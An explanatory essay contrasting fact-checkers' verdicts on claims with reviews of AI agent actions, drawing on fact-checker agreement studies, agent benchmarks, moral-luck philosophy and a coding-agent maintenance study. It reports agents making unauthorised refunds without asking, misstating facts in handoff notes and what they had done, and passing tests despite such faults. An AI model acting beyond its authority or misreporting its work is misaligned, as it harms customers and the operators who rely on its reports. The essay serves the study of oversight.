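# Checking true-or-false claims versus judging agent actions with delayed consequences

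## How claims are checked and how agent actions are reviewed

Fact-checking is the practice of comparing a public statement with evidence and publishing a verdict on its accuracy. Two of the best-known fact-checking organisations are Snopes, which started in 1994 and became known for checking internet rumours, and PolitiFact, which has rated American politicians since 2007. Action review is a newer practice in which a person or another model judges whether an AI agent acted well. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or issuing refunds.

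Checking a claim and reviewing an agent's action both end in a verdict, but they judge different things. The claim "the parcel arrived nine days late" is true or false, and a tracking record will probably settle it. If an agent refunds the customer because of the delay, the reviewer must judge whether the refund was a good idea. That depends on what the shop allows, what the agent knew, and in part on things that have not happened yet.

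### The steps of a fact-check

Fact-checkers don't check most public statements, so they start by choosing which ones to check. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) says that staff ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may mislead, whether it matters, whether other people will repeat it, and whether an ordinary person would hear it and wonder if it was true. Full Fact, a British charity, gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's lives (*How we fact check*).

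Next, the checker determines exactly what the speaker claimed. PolitiFact's writers look at the statement's exact wording, including any words that soften it, and at its context. Full Fact also tries to work out what point the speaker is making, because a speaker can use correct figures to support a wrong conclusion. Checkers then usually ask the speaker for a source. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on whoever made the claim.

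On paper, the rules for evidence are fairly strict. EFCSN's *Code of Standards*, which binds the members of a European network of fact-checkers, requires at least two sources for the central claim unless only one relevant source exists. Primary sources are preferred, and members must set out the evidence that appears to support the claim and the evidence that appears to undermine it. Someone other than the author must edit the piece.

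PolitiFact then gives the claim one of six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire, the last for statements that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. The writer recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides. In *10 years of fact-checking*, Holan (2017), then PolitiFact's editor, recalls that the staff used to ask whether a claim "felt" like one rating or another, and that they wrote official definitions only after critics called some ratings arbitrary. By 2017 the editors were working through four questions: whether the statement is literally true, whether it has another reading, what evidence the speaker had, and how PolitiFact had rated similar claims before. Because of the last question, past ratings serve somewhat like legal precedents.

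PolitiFact's editors also rule on a statement using the information available when the speaker made it, so a politician who quoted the right unemployment figure in March has not said anything false if the figure changes in April.

Finally, the checker publishes the finding with its sources and corrects it if necessary. Under the European code, members should give readers enough information to repeat the check, where possible. If PolitiFact's editors find a serious mistake, they reconvene the panel, rewrite the item and put the correction at the top. A wrong rating may mislead people for a week, but correction works tolerably well for claims because the statement and most of the evidence are still available when the panel meets again.

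### What fact-checkers decline to rate

PolitiFact's rule on opinions is "We don't check opinions". Other organisations also exclude predictions. DUBAWA's *Our Fact-Check Process*, from West Africa, excludes "baseless opinions or predictions" because these are "terribly hard to prove" or disprove. FactCheckNI's *Process*, from Northern Ireland, accepts only claims about past or present actions, not those that are "speculative about the future".

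A statement about the future does not always count as a prediction, because present facts may be enough to check it. In September 2009 Barack Obama remarked that "Mathematically, the White Sox can still get in the playoffs", and Adair rated it True. The September standings were enough to settle whether the team could still reach the October playoffs. A checker can also test the evidence behind a forecast instead of the forecast itself. When a claim circulated that new carbon regulations would add $17 billion a year to American electricity bills, PolitiFact examined the study behind the number rather than estimating future bills. It found that the study did not reflect the actual proposal.

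Some fact-checkers do check predictions. Channel 4's FactCheck in Britain checked many during the 2017 election campaign, and PolitiFact uses separate meters to track campaign promises until there is something to rate. Still, fact-checkers usually wait for the outcome or decline to check the prediction. A person whom an agent asks to approve a plan can't really do either, because withholding a decision stops the work, and approving the plan means judging a forecast that most fact-checkers would decline to check.

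### How far fact-checkers agree

If the procedure works, two organisations that follow it should reach the same verdict on the same claim. How often they do depends a lot on what counts as the same verdict.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact had published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their software found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these and different ratings to 228, or 30.4%. The researchers then read the 228 by hand to find out why:

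- In 98 cases the scales differed. Snopes has labels such as Miscaptioned and Scam that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59 the checkers put the weight in different places. Both sites found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21% in 2022, but PolitiFact chose Mostly False over False because office budgets had gone up.
- In 57 the software had paired claims that were not really the same, such as "five people died" and "only one person died" in the Capitol riot of January 2021.
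- In 13 the difference was timing. Snopes rated as Unproven a story that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False.

The remaining case concerns Ben Carson, the former presidential candidate, who wrote in 2014 that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should face deportation and lose his citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that he said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated it Mostly True. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because it thought "anyone" could include any American. Even here, the two sites used the same quotation and disagreed about what it meant.

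Lee and colleagues show that the two sites hardly ever reach opposite conclusions about the facts, but the figure of one conflict in 749 matched claims somewhat overstates their agreement. The 59 differences of focus are disagreements about what a claim means, which is what a reader looking up a rating wants settled. With the 57 bad matches excluded, the sites still gave different ratings to 171 of the remaining 692 claims, about a quarter.

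Other comparisons found less agreement. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only one statement in ten had been checked by both. They agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often in the middle of the scale, around Half True and Mostly False. An earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported a Cohen's κ of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lim considered this much too low by the standards of social science, though the figure does not appear in the published abstract.

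Lim's study and the one by Lee's team both used claims that the organisations had chosen themselves. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) instead gave three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The checkers researched each article and rated it true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and each gave a different answer for the remaining 8.7%. Fleiss's κ, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two raters, was 0.38. The checkers also scored accuracy on numerical scales, and those scores had an average correlation of 0.62 (0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest).

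A fourth study, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), helps to reconcile the numbers. It compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post had rated Donald Trump's statements during his first term. The two almost never disagreed about whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was correlated only moderately, at 0.451. For example, the Post gave Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers". PolitiFact rated the claim Half True because he had once received an award for donating land. The agreement about which statements were false should be discounted somewhat, because the Post's database contained only statements that its staff had judged false or misleading. However, the researchers searched that database for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or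 Mostly True and found only one.

Professional fact-checkers mostly agree about the facts but agree less about how to label a claim. Their disagreements are concentrated in claims that are partly true or have more than one reading. Disagreement probably also increases when checkers cannot skip unclear cases, as when someone must review whatever an agent does.

### What happens in an agent run

A run starts with a task. The agent makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, and gets back an observation. It chooses its next call based on that observation, and repeats this until it stops. The full record of actions and observations is called the trajectory.

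In a hypothetical case, a customer of an online shop complains about a late parcel. The agent opens the ticket and finds from the tracking record that the parcel arrived nine days late. It fetches the refund policy, confirms the customer's identity, calls the payment tool to refund $80, sends a confirmation and closes the ticket. The trajectory records these steps in order. A fact-checker could verify the claims about the delay, the customer's identity and the content of the policy, but the decision to pay the refund isn't a claim that can be checked in the same way.

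Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the final state is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For a refund task like the one above, the guide outlines several checks. One looks in the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, another looks in the trajectory for an identity check and a payment of no more than 100, and a third limits the conversation to ten turns. A language model judges more subjective matters, such as whether the agent explained the result clearly and relied on the policy it had fetched.

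A politician's statement is fixed, but an agent can attempt the same task twice and act differently. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. A verdict on one attempt, even a correct one, is therefore fairly weak evidence about the next.

### Reviewing before, during and after the run

Advance review takes place before the agent acts. The agent writes a plan, and the person who set the task reads it, sometimes with a second model's help. The plan is very easy to change at this point, but neither the reviewer nor the agent knows yet what the tools will return. In the refund case, nobody has opened the tracking record.

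Live review checks individual actions during the run. The familiar form is a prompt for a person to allow or refuse a command. Since a long run can contain hundreds of commands, a monitoring model often screens them first and passes only the suspicious ones to a person. A developer might use live review for code that the agent is about to execute in a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from real systems. Unlike an advance reviewer, a live reviewer can see what the agent has seen so far. But the agent may be idle until the reviewer decides, so there is pressure to decide quickly.

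Anthropic describes three kinds of grader for reviewing an agent's finished run: code, language models and human experts. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it tends to reject good solutions that its author did not foresee. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, was marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the expected one. Language models handle open-ended work better, but their scores vary between readings of the same run, and people have to calibrate them. Human experts set the standard, but they are too slow and expensive to review most runs.

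In code review, a colleague reads an agent's change to a program after the run is over but before the code is in use, so the review takes place before the agent's actions have had most of their effects.

Anthropic also recommends writing test tasks so that two experts working separately would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Many of the articles that Allen and colleagues gave their fact-checkers would probably not meet this standard. A test designer can rewrite an ambiguous task, but outside testing the agent works from a real customer's vague request, and quite possibly nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as success.

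### Fact-checking as a test case for oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. The volume of work deserves as much attention as its difficulty, because a competent engineer could probably understand any one of an agent's actions in a day, but nobody has a day to spend on each. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the general aim as using AI to extend human judgement, and lists proposals such as AI critics, which point out flaws for a human judge, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides.

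Testing these proposals requires questions that people find hard but that have known answers, and fact-checking has plenty. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study that combined human and AI ratings of single sentences, because models already in use make false statements and human raters already find them hard to catch. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. Its selection criteria favoured claims that reliable sources could verify and excluded highly time-dependent content. There are already signs that results from one kind of task may not hold for others. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a simple combination of human and AI judgments over a wider range of tasks, and the gain over AI alone was 0.4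 percentage points. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items.

Leaving out time-dependent claims is sensible for anyone who needs an answer key, but it also leaves out much of what makes agents hard to supervise. The shop's refund may look fine today, and next month the shop may learn that it went to a fraudster. A reviewer who approved deleting a database cannot restore it by publishing a correction. Fact-checkers have spent decades working out how to judge statements carefully and in public. How much of their method works for judging actions when some of the consequences are still to come?

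## What a verdict on a claim and a verdict on an action assert

A fact-checker who rates a claim True asserts only that the claim is true, and cites evidence for it. If the shop promised the parcel for 3 March and the courier delivered it on 12 March, then "the parcel arrived nine days late" is true, regardless of why the customer said it or what the shop did next.

A reviewer who calls the refund "right" could mean several things. They may mean that the shop allowed the agent to pay it. This is a verdict on authorisation, meaning what the person in charge has allowed, whether stated or reasonably implied. They may mean that paying was a good choice given what the agent could know at the time, which is a process judgment, or that paying turned out well, which is an outcome judgment. Each of these is true or false, and one can be true when another is false. The word "right", or a pass mark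 on a test, doesn't show which one the reviewer meant.

Automated tests of agents often record only the outcome. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas ran three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, flagging broken rules, false statements and ignored requests. Depending on the model, it flagged at least one of these faults in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had passed. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs themselves and upheld about 94% of the flags, so false alarms are a minor worry, but reading only flagged runs can't reveal what the judge missed.

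In the airline runs, between 24% and 35% of the errors were actions or decisions by the agent that broke policy. Most of the rest were false statements about the rules, the booking or what the agent had done, many of which an ordinary fact-check could catch. The 27–78% is therefore not the share of successes in which the agent did something forbidden.

### Eight refunds

Suppose the shop lets its agent refund any customer who complains about delivery, up to a fixed limit, and requires a manager's approval above that. The order cost $80. The limit is $100 in the first four rows below and $50 in the last four. The agent can choose whether to pay the refund and whether to open the tracking record first. "Well chosen" does not take permission into account, since it would otherwise repeat the authorisation column.

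| Limit | What the agent does | What comes out later | Authorised? | Well chosen? | Turned out well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Opens the record, sees the delay, pays | The customer orders again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $100 | Opens the record, sees the delay, pays | The customer also has her bank reverse the original payment, and collects twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| $100 | Pays without opening the record | The parcel was nine days late, and the customer orders again | Yes | No | Yes |
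| $100 | Pays without opening the record | The parcel had arrived on time | Yes | No | No |
| $50 | Opens the record, sees the delay, pays without asking the manager | The customer orders again | No | Yes | Yes |
| $50 | Opens the record, sees the delay, pays without asking the manager | The customer collects twice | No | Yes | No |
| $50 | Pays without opening the record or asking the manager | The parcel was nine days late, and the customer orders again | No | No | Yes |
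| $50 | Pays without opening the record or asking the manager | The parcel had arrived on time | No | No | No |

The claim that the parcel arrived nine days late is true in six of the eight rows, and across those six rows, every column contains both a yes and a no. So even a perfect check of the claim doesn't settle any of the three verdicts on the refund.

The agent that pays without looking and happens to be right is lucky, and philosophers have argued for decades about how much such luck should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, yet most also accept that nobody should be judged on what they couldn't control. Legal rules also differ. In the United States, murder carries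 a heavier punishment than attempted murder, while the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, prescribes the same punishment for attempts and completed crimes, at least for some offences.

An operator deciding whether to trust the agent again has an easier question than a court does. The agent controlled whether it opened the record, not whether the customer was honest, so the unopened record is the better guide to how it will handle the next hundred refunds. One run that Cao and colleagues examined was a reckless success. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a "Gold member". τ-bench gave the run full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and changed nothing in the database. A colleague who believed the note would probably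 have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

In a standard example of a careful action that fails, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident, killing the runaway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results), some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly and call it "blameless wrongdoing". The phrase separates the result from the fault, as the second row of the table does. Keeping them separate is hard because people who know how a case ended tend to let the outcome affect how they judge the choice.

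The process judgment here is based on what the agent could know, which is a stricter standard than what it did know. The same discussion gives the example of Bob, who feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he didn't notice the rot. He didn't foresee that they would get sick, but he easily could have, so he did wrong only if foreseeable consequences count as well as foreseen ones. Similarly, the agent could have opened the tracking record with one tool call, so it counts as able to know what was in the record even if it never looked. It could not have known about the customer's later call to her bank, which was not in any record it could have opened.

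The last of the three cases, an unauthorised action that helps, is probably the hardest. In another of the τ-bench runs, a customer moving to a cheaper flight asked for the refund as a certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent refunded $2,580 to the customer's gift card instead, without asking. The run passed because the task's author had intended the money to go to that card, although nobody in the conversation had agreed to it.

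Sometimes the fault lies in the rule. *PolicyBank* (2026) points out that the airline's written policy in τ-bench offers compensation for a delay only to customers who want to change or cancel their booking. Someone who suffers the same delay and keeps the booking gets nothing, which the policy's designers did not intend. An agent that pays such a customer breaks the written rule and does what the rule was for. (*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats a nearly identical clause as ambiguous, so whether the payment is unauthorised at all is open to dispute.)

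The checks for customer-service agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) flag any agent that gives in to an emotional appeal and makes an unauthorised exception, whether or not the exception did any good. There is a decent case for this strictness. Suppose a manager sets a $50 limit on refunds because she can't examine every one. If the agent exceeds the limit whenever it thinks best, the limit protects her no more than the agent's own judgment would. But if most of the unauthorised refunds turn out well, she should consider raising the limit, and she can only notice that they do if the reviewer records the breach and the result separately.

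### Compared with what?

The process judgment can be written as a formula. After a history h, the value of action a is

E[U | h, a] − E[U | h, b]

Here h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, U is a number measuring how good the result is, and E is the average over possible results, weighted by their probability. b is whatever alternative the reviewer thinks a should be compared with. If the difference is positive, a was a better choice than b given the information in h.

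The formula does not include permission. The outcome judgment has the same form, but replaces the first average with the actual result and the second with the result that b would have produced. The second result is counterfactual, so a reviewer has to estimate it, for example by replaying the run from the same point with a different action.

U also needs care, because a poor measure of the result can reverse the verdict. In one τ-bench conversation, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. The agent refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which she accepted. She then ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking, and the run received full marks because the database had not changed. Cao and colleagues point out that the run would have scored zero if the agent had completed the booking, even though the policy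 allowed it and the customer had agreed to it.

Suppose that U counts only the shop's money and that losing a customer costs $200 in future profit. If the agent does nothing about a parcel this late, 60% of customers leave, for an expected loss of $120. If it refunds the $80, only 5% leave, and the expected loss is $90, including the refund. The refund is therefore worth $30 more than doing nothing.

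In the table above, the agent could only refund in full or not at all. Suppose the shop usually gives a $20 voucher, after which 30% of customers leave. The expected loss is then $80, and the full refund is worth minus $10 compared with the voucher. If the best option is a $30 partial refund, after which 10% leave, the expected loss is $50 and the full refund is worth minus $40. The sign of the answer changes with b, even though the refund, the customer and the evidence stay the same.

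The agent that never opened the tracking record made a bad choice, though it looks acceptable when compared only with doing nothing. If one complaint in ten is false and losing a dishonest customer costs nothing, paying every complaint unchecked is better than doing nothing by $19 on average, but opening the record first would have been better by another $8.

A claim can be checked without comparing it to an alternative. The parcel was nine days late regardless of what else the customer might have written. Some claims do contain a comparison, such as "the new courier has halved our delays", but the speaker asserted that comparison, and the checker has to establish exactly what it means and test it. A person reviewing an action usually has to choose what to compare it with, and three choices are common.

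The natural way to judge whether an agent helped or hurt is to compare its performance with doing nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define the baseline value as the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and treat it as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. They object to the common practice of measuring agents against the best possible performance, because an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. The refund that scores minus $40 against the best option is an example. Performance below the baseline is not necessarily disastrous (their example is a robot that knocks over a vase), so they add a second, usually far lower reference point to measure how bad a detrimental result is.

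But doing nothing can be harmful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. They also distinguish between doing nothing from the start of the run and doing nothing from the latest step. In the shop, doing nothing from the start means that nobody ever answered the ticket, while doing nothing from the latest step means breaking a promise if the agent has already told the customer that her money is on its way.

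Lindner's team discussed agents that are penalized for departing from the baseline, and both versions of the baseline can give such agents bad incentives. When departures are measured from the start, an agent that has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back. When they are measured from the latest step, an agent that opened the front door to go shopping may gain nothing by closing it, even if the wind is about to blow over a vase indoors. A reviewer who applied either baseline mechanically would make the same mistakes in giving credit.

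Comparing the agent's action with the usual procedure takes into account what people had a right to expect. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a doctor who fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require, and a bystander who also doesn't give it. The patient dies in both cases. Compared with the guideline treatment, the doctor did harm. The bystander had no duty to treat anyone, so the natural comparison is with not treating, and on that comparison he did no harm, though he may still deserve criticism for not helping. Comparing with the usual procedure can't reveal that the procedure itself is bad. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of an allergic reaction to the drug, the doctor's action is the same as the one it is compared with, so the measured harm is zero.

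*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a fixed standard, a default level of well-being. An action counts as harmful only if it leaves the person below that level and worse off than an alternative would have. The reviewer still has to choose the default, and the paper acknowledges that the verdict depends heavily on that choice. Richens and his co-authors liken the question "was it harmful?" to "was the treatment effective?", which nobody can answer without knowing what the treatment is being compared with.

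They also prove that the difference in the formula always equals the expected benefit of a minus its expected harm, both measured against b. Two actions can therefore have the same value but do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both raise survival by 30 points, to 80%. But the first kills no one who would have lived without it, while the second kills one in five of the patients who would have recovered untreated, or 10% of all patients. Most doctors would not rate the treatments equally, but a reviewer who looks only at the difference in the formula will.

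### Right on the evidence and right on the facts

Philosophers use a standard case to show how judging a choice on the chooser's evidence can conflict with judging it on all the facts. Donald Regan devised it in 1980, and Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, retold it with a doctor and three drugs. This section uses Michael Zimmerman's version, as reported by Smith (2011) in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*.

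Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would certainly cure him partially. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and on her evidence each is equally likely to be the cure. Giving him nothing would leave him permanently incurable. A is in fact the cure. Zimmerman assigns values of 50 to a complete cure, 40 to a partial cure, 0 to permanent illness and −100 to death.

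| Option | Value on Jill's evidence | Value on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

Jill ought to give A on the facts but B on her evidence, and almost everyone agrees that a sensible doctor would give B. The case is useful because Jill knows in advance that B is not the best option on the facts, so it isn't bad luck when a reviewer later finds a better one. A reviewer who compares each doctor's choice with the best option on the facts will mark Jill down by 10 points every time, but will find no fault with a doctor who tossed a coin between A and C and happened to pick A.

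Philosophers disagree about whether "ought" applies to both answers about Jill. Zimmerman thinks it applies only to the one based on her evidence. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong, and that a conscientious Jill would give B while knowing that it isn't best on the facts. He concludes that falling short of the best on the facts can't be what makes an act wrong. Smith replies that the same argument also counts against Zimmerman's own view. Her example is Harry, a doctor who can't estimate any probabilities. A colleague reliably tells him that leaving a patient's tremor untreated doesn't have the highest expected value. But the worst result of doing nothing scores −30, while the worst results of the two treatments, which could each cost the patient the use of a hand, score −110 and −160. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would do nothing,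 although he knows that this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard.

Someone reviewing a finished run can include both verdicts in the report, so they don't have to take sides in this dispute. Someone asked to approve a plan is in Jill's position and has to give one answer, which can only be the verdict based on the evidence. The reviewer may well be in Harry's position, with no good figures for the probabilities. Then "well chosen" can't simply mean "highest expected value" and may have to mean something cruder, such as avoiding the worst result.

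Claims have a milder version of this problem. A fact-checker can rate a claim True on good evidence and be wrong, but when better evidence arrives, the checker replaces the old rating, because both ratings answer the same question. In contrast, when the shop learns that its customer collected twice, it has a reason to change its judgment of the outcome but not its judgment of the process, so the two judgments can still differ however much anyone learns.

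### Claims that are true but misleading

An accurate statement can still mislead, and fact-checkers' ratings allow for this. According to Adair, PolitiFact rates a statement True only if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing. A statement that is partially accurate but leaves out important details is rated Half True. A PolitiFact rating is therefore also a judgment about what the speaker left out.

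Omissions can matter a great deal. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a study of Facebook posts about Covid-19 vaccines, in which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content, much of it factual, discouraged vaccination 46 times as much as the misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged. Flagging probably accounts for some of that gap, because it curbed the false posts. Even so, a verdict that covers only literal truth would have missed most of the damage.

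A typical example is an accurate report that a healthy young person died after a vaccination. Calling it misleading means comparing what readers now believe with what they would have believed if the report had also said how rare such deaths are. That is a b. Estimating how many people then refused the vaccine also requires a U. So the objection is right that a verdict of "misleading" has much the same structure as a verdict on an action, since publishing a statement is an action. This similarity may also explain why Snopes and PolitiFact sometimes rated a claim differently when they agreed about the facts.

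The gap between the two kinds of verdict narrows less than this suggests, because a checker can usually correct a misleading claim by adding another claim. Suppose the customer's parcel did arrive nine days late, but she had asked the courier to hold it for a week and didn't mention this. Her complaint is true but misleading. The missing fact is in the courier's records, and adding it gives readers a fair picture of the delay. The shop still has to judge how much to refund for the other two days, whether the agent may pay that much without asking, and what the customer is likely to do afterwards, none of which is in the courier's records.

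## Effects that appear only after the review

What the customer does after her refund may take weeks to come out. If she also has her bank reverse the original payment, the shop learns about it long after the reviewer approved the refund. How much the delay matters depends on three times: when the reviewer must decide, when it becomes too late to undo the action, and when the effect shows. These can fall in different orders, as in four hypothetical cases:

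| Action | Reviewer must decide | Last chance to undo it | Effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 to a customer who will also go to her bank | Within minutes, while she waits | That night, when the payment settles | Three weeks later |
| Release a change that crashes the checkout page | Before the release | Months later | Within minutes of the release |
| Delete customer records that have no backup | Before the command runs | The moment it runs | When somebody next needs a record |
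| Accept a change that makes a program hard to extend | Before the change joins the program | No fixed point, but the cost rises with every later change | When somebody tries to extend the program |

In all four cases, the reviewer decides before the effect appears, so the delay alone doesn't separate the harmless cases from the serious ones. Whether the effect appears while the action can still be undone matters more. Missing the checkout crash is a mistake, but customers will complain within minutes and a developer can undo the change, whereas the review is the only safeguard against losing the deleted records.

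People can change these times, but doing so has drawbacks. A shop that holds refunds overnight has more time to cancel them, but its customers wait longer for their money. A developer who releases a change to 1% of users first will see a crash while it affects few people. If nobody can change the times, the reviewer may need a separate rule for holding irreversible actions.

Fact-checkers seldom face this problem. Snopes could rate the story about DMX's vaccination Unproven and wait for better evidence, and a fact-checker can correct a page for as long as it is online.

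### Hidden effects and future effects

An effect that appears late may be a hidden effect, meaning one that was already determined at the time of the review and that the right test would have revealed. For example, if the parcel had arrived on time, the refund was a mistake from the start, and the tracking record would have shown it. A future effect depends on events after the review, so no test at the time can show whether it will happen. The double payment is a future effect if the customer decides to phone her bank only after the refund.

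The same loss can be a hidden effect or one that appears only after the review. Suppose the customer disputed the payment with her bank before the agent refunded it. The double payment was then a hidden effect, and the shop's payment company may well have had a record of the dispute.

Hidden effects and future effects need different remedies. Better tests catch hidden effects, but a manager who puts one down to bad luck will never add the missing test. A reviewer can deal with future effects only by forecasting them, keeping the action reversible, or looking again later. Ordering more checks of the tracking record after a future effect will slow down refunds without preventing the next loss.

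Software can have future effects as well as hidden ones, even though a program's code is fixed once it is written. The test that exposes a fault may need other code that nobody has written yet, and there is no limit to the code people might write. If that test depends on choices people make after the review, the effect is a future one. In practice the distinction is partly a matter of degree, because an experienced reviewer can often guess what a project will need next.

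Software is still a good place to study the distinction. Projects keep their whole history, so researchers can go back to an old task, let an agent do it, and see how the agent's changes affect later work.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did this with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each change became a task with a short instruction, the developers' solution, and tests for the requested behaviour. The agents never saw these tests.

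An agent did the first task in a sequence and then attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The task, agent and tests were the same in both runs, so any difference in success came from the starting code or from chance. The researchers had also replayed the developers' solutions in order and confirmed that the earlier tests kept passing, except for a few that the developers had deliberately made obsolete. Any other earlier test that failed on the agent's code therefore failed because of something the agent had done.

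Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of these tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs began with identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

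The gap grew to 14.0 points when success also required all the earlier tests to pass. The table uses this stricter standard and splits the pairs by the state of the code the agent had left for itself.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
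| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |

Part of the large gap in the top row comes from how success was defined, because an agent that started from faulty code had to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned. But even when only the new task counted, agents in that group succeeded 7.6 points less often. The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. The researchers then dropped 28 of those pairs because the earlier work had already solved the new task or because they couldn't check whether it had. In the remaining pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

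This pattern suggests hidden effects. The faults were already in the code when the agent finished the earlier task, and the benchmark's tests would have revealed them then. If the trouble had come from working code that was awkward to extend, it should have appeared among the 647 pairs too.

However, the result doesn't show that the agents were careless, because they never saw the tests. A reviewer might not have had them either. For 192 of the 300 tasks, the tests came from the developers' own change, which in a real project would not exist yet when the reviewer received the agent's version. For the other 108, the researchers wrote tests from the instruction without consulting the developers' solution, and a reviewer could have done the same. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, any reviewer would have noticed without a test that the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding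 task.

The good result for code that passed its tests comes from easier tasks, as the success rates when starting from developers' code show (54.3% against 23.7%). The result also covers only small changes, typically about 17 lines, and at most two later steps. An agent always did the later work on the code, so the study didn't test whether people would have found it harder to follow.

Two cases that Pan's team describes show the difference between the two kinds of effect. In a library for reading patches (files that list edits to a program), the agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as a string of text. It split the text into lines and lost the line endings, and the tests for that task failed. On the next task, it found its own faulty method in the code and copied it. The same agent solved that next task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own. This was a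 hidden effect, because a test with a realistic string would have caught the error immediately.

The other case is closer to a future effect. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, where some names that the old code used no longer exist. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that was then added to the project relied on the missing names. When the agent later had to make the library accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed in code unrelated to weekdays.

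No test of the program's behaviour at the time of the first change would have caught this, though a reviewer might have asked why the fix covered only part of the file. The benchmark probably overstates the harm, because the developers wrote the additional code for their own version of the file. Anyone adding it to the agent's version would probably have found the missing names straight away.

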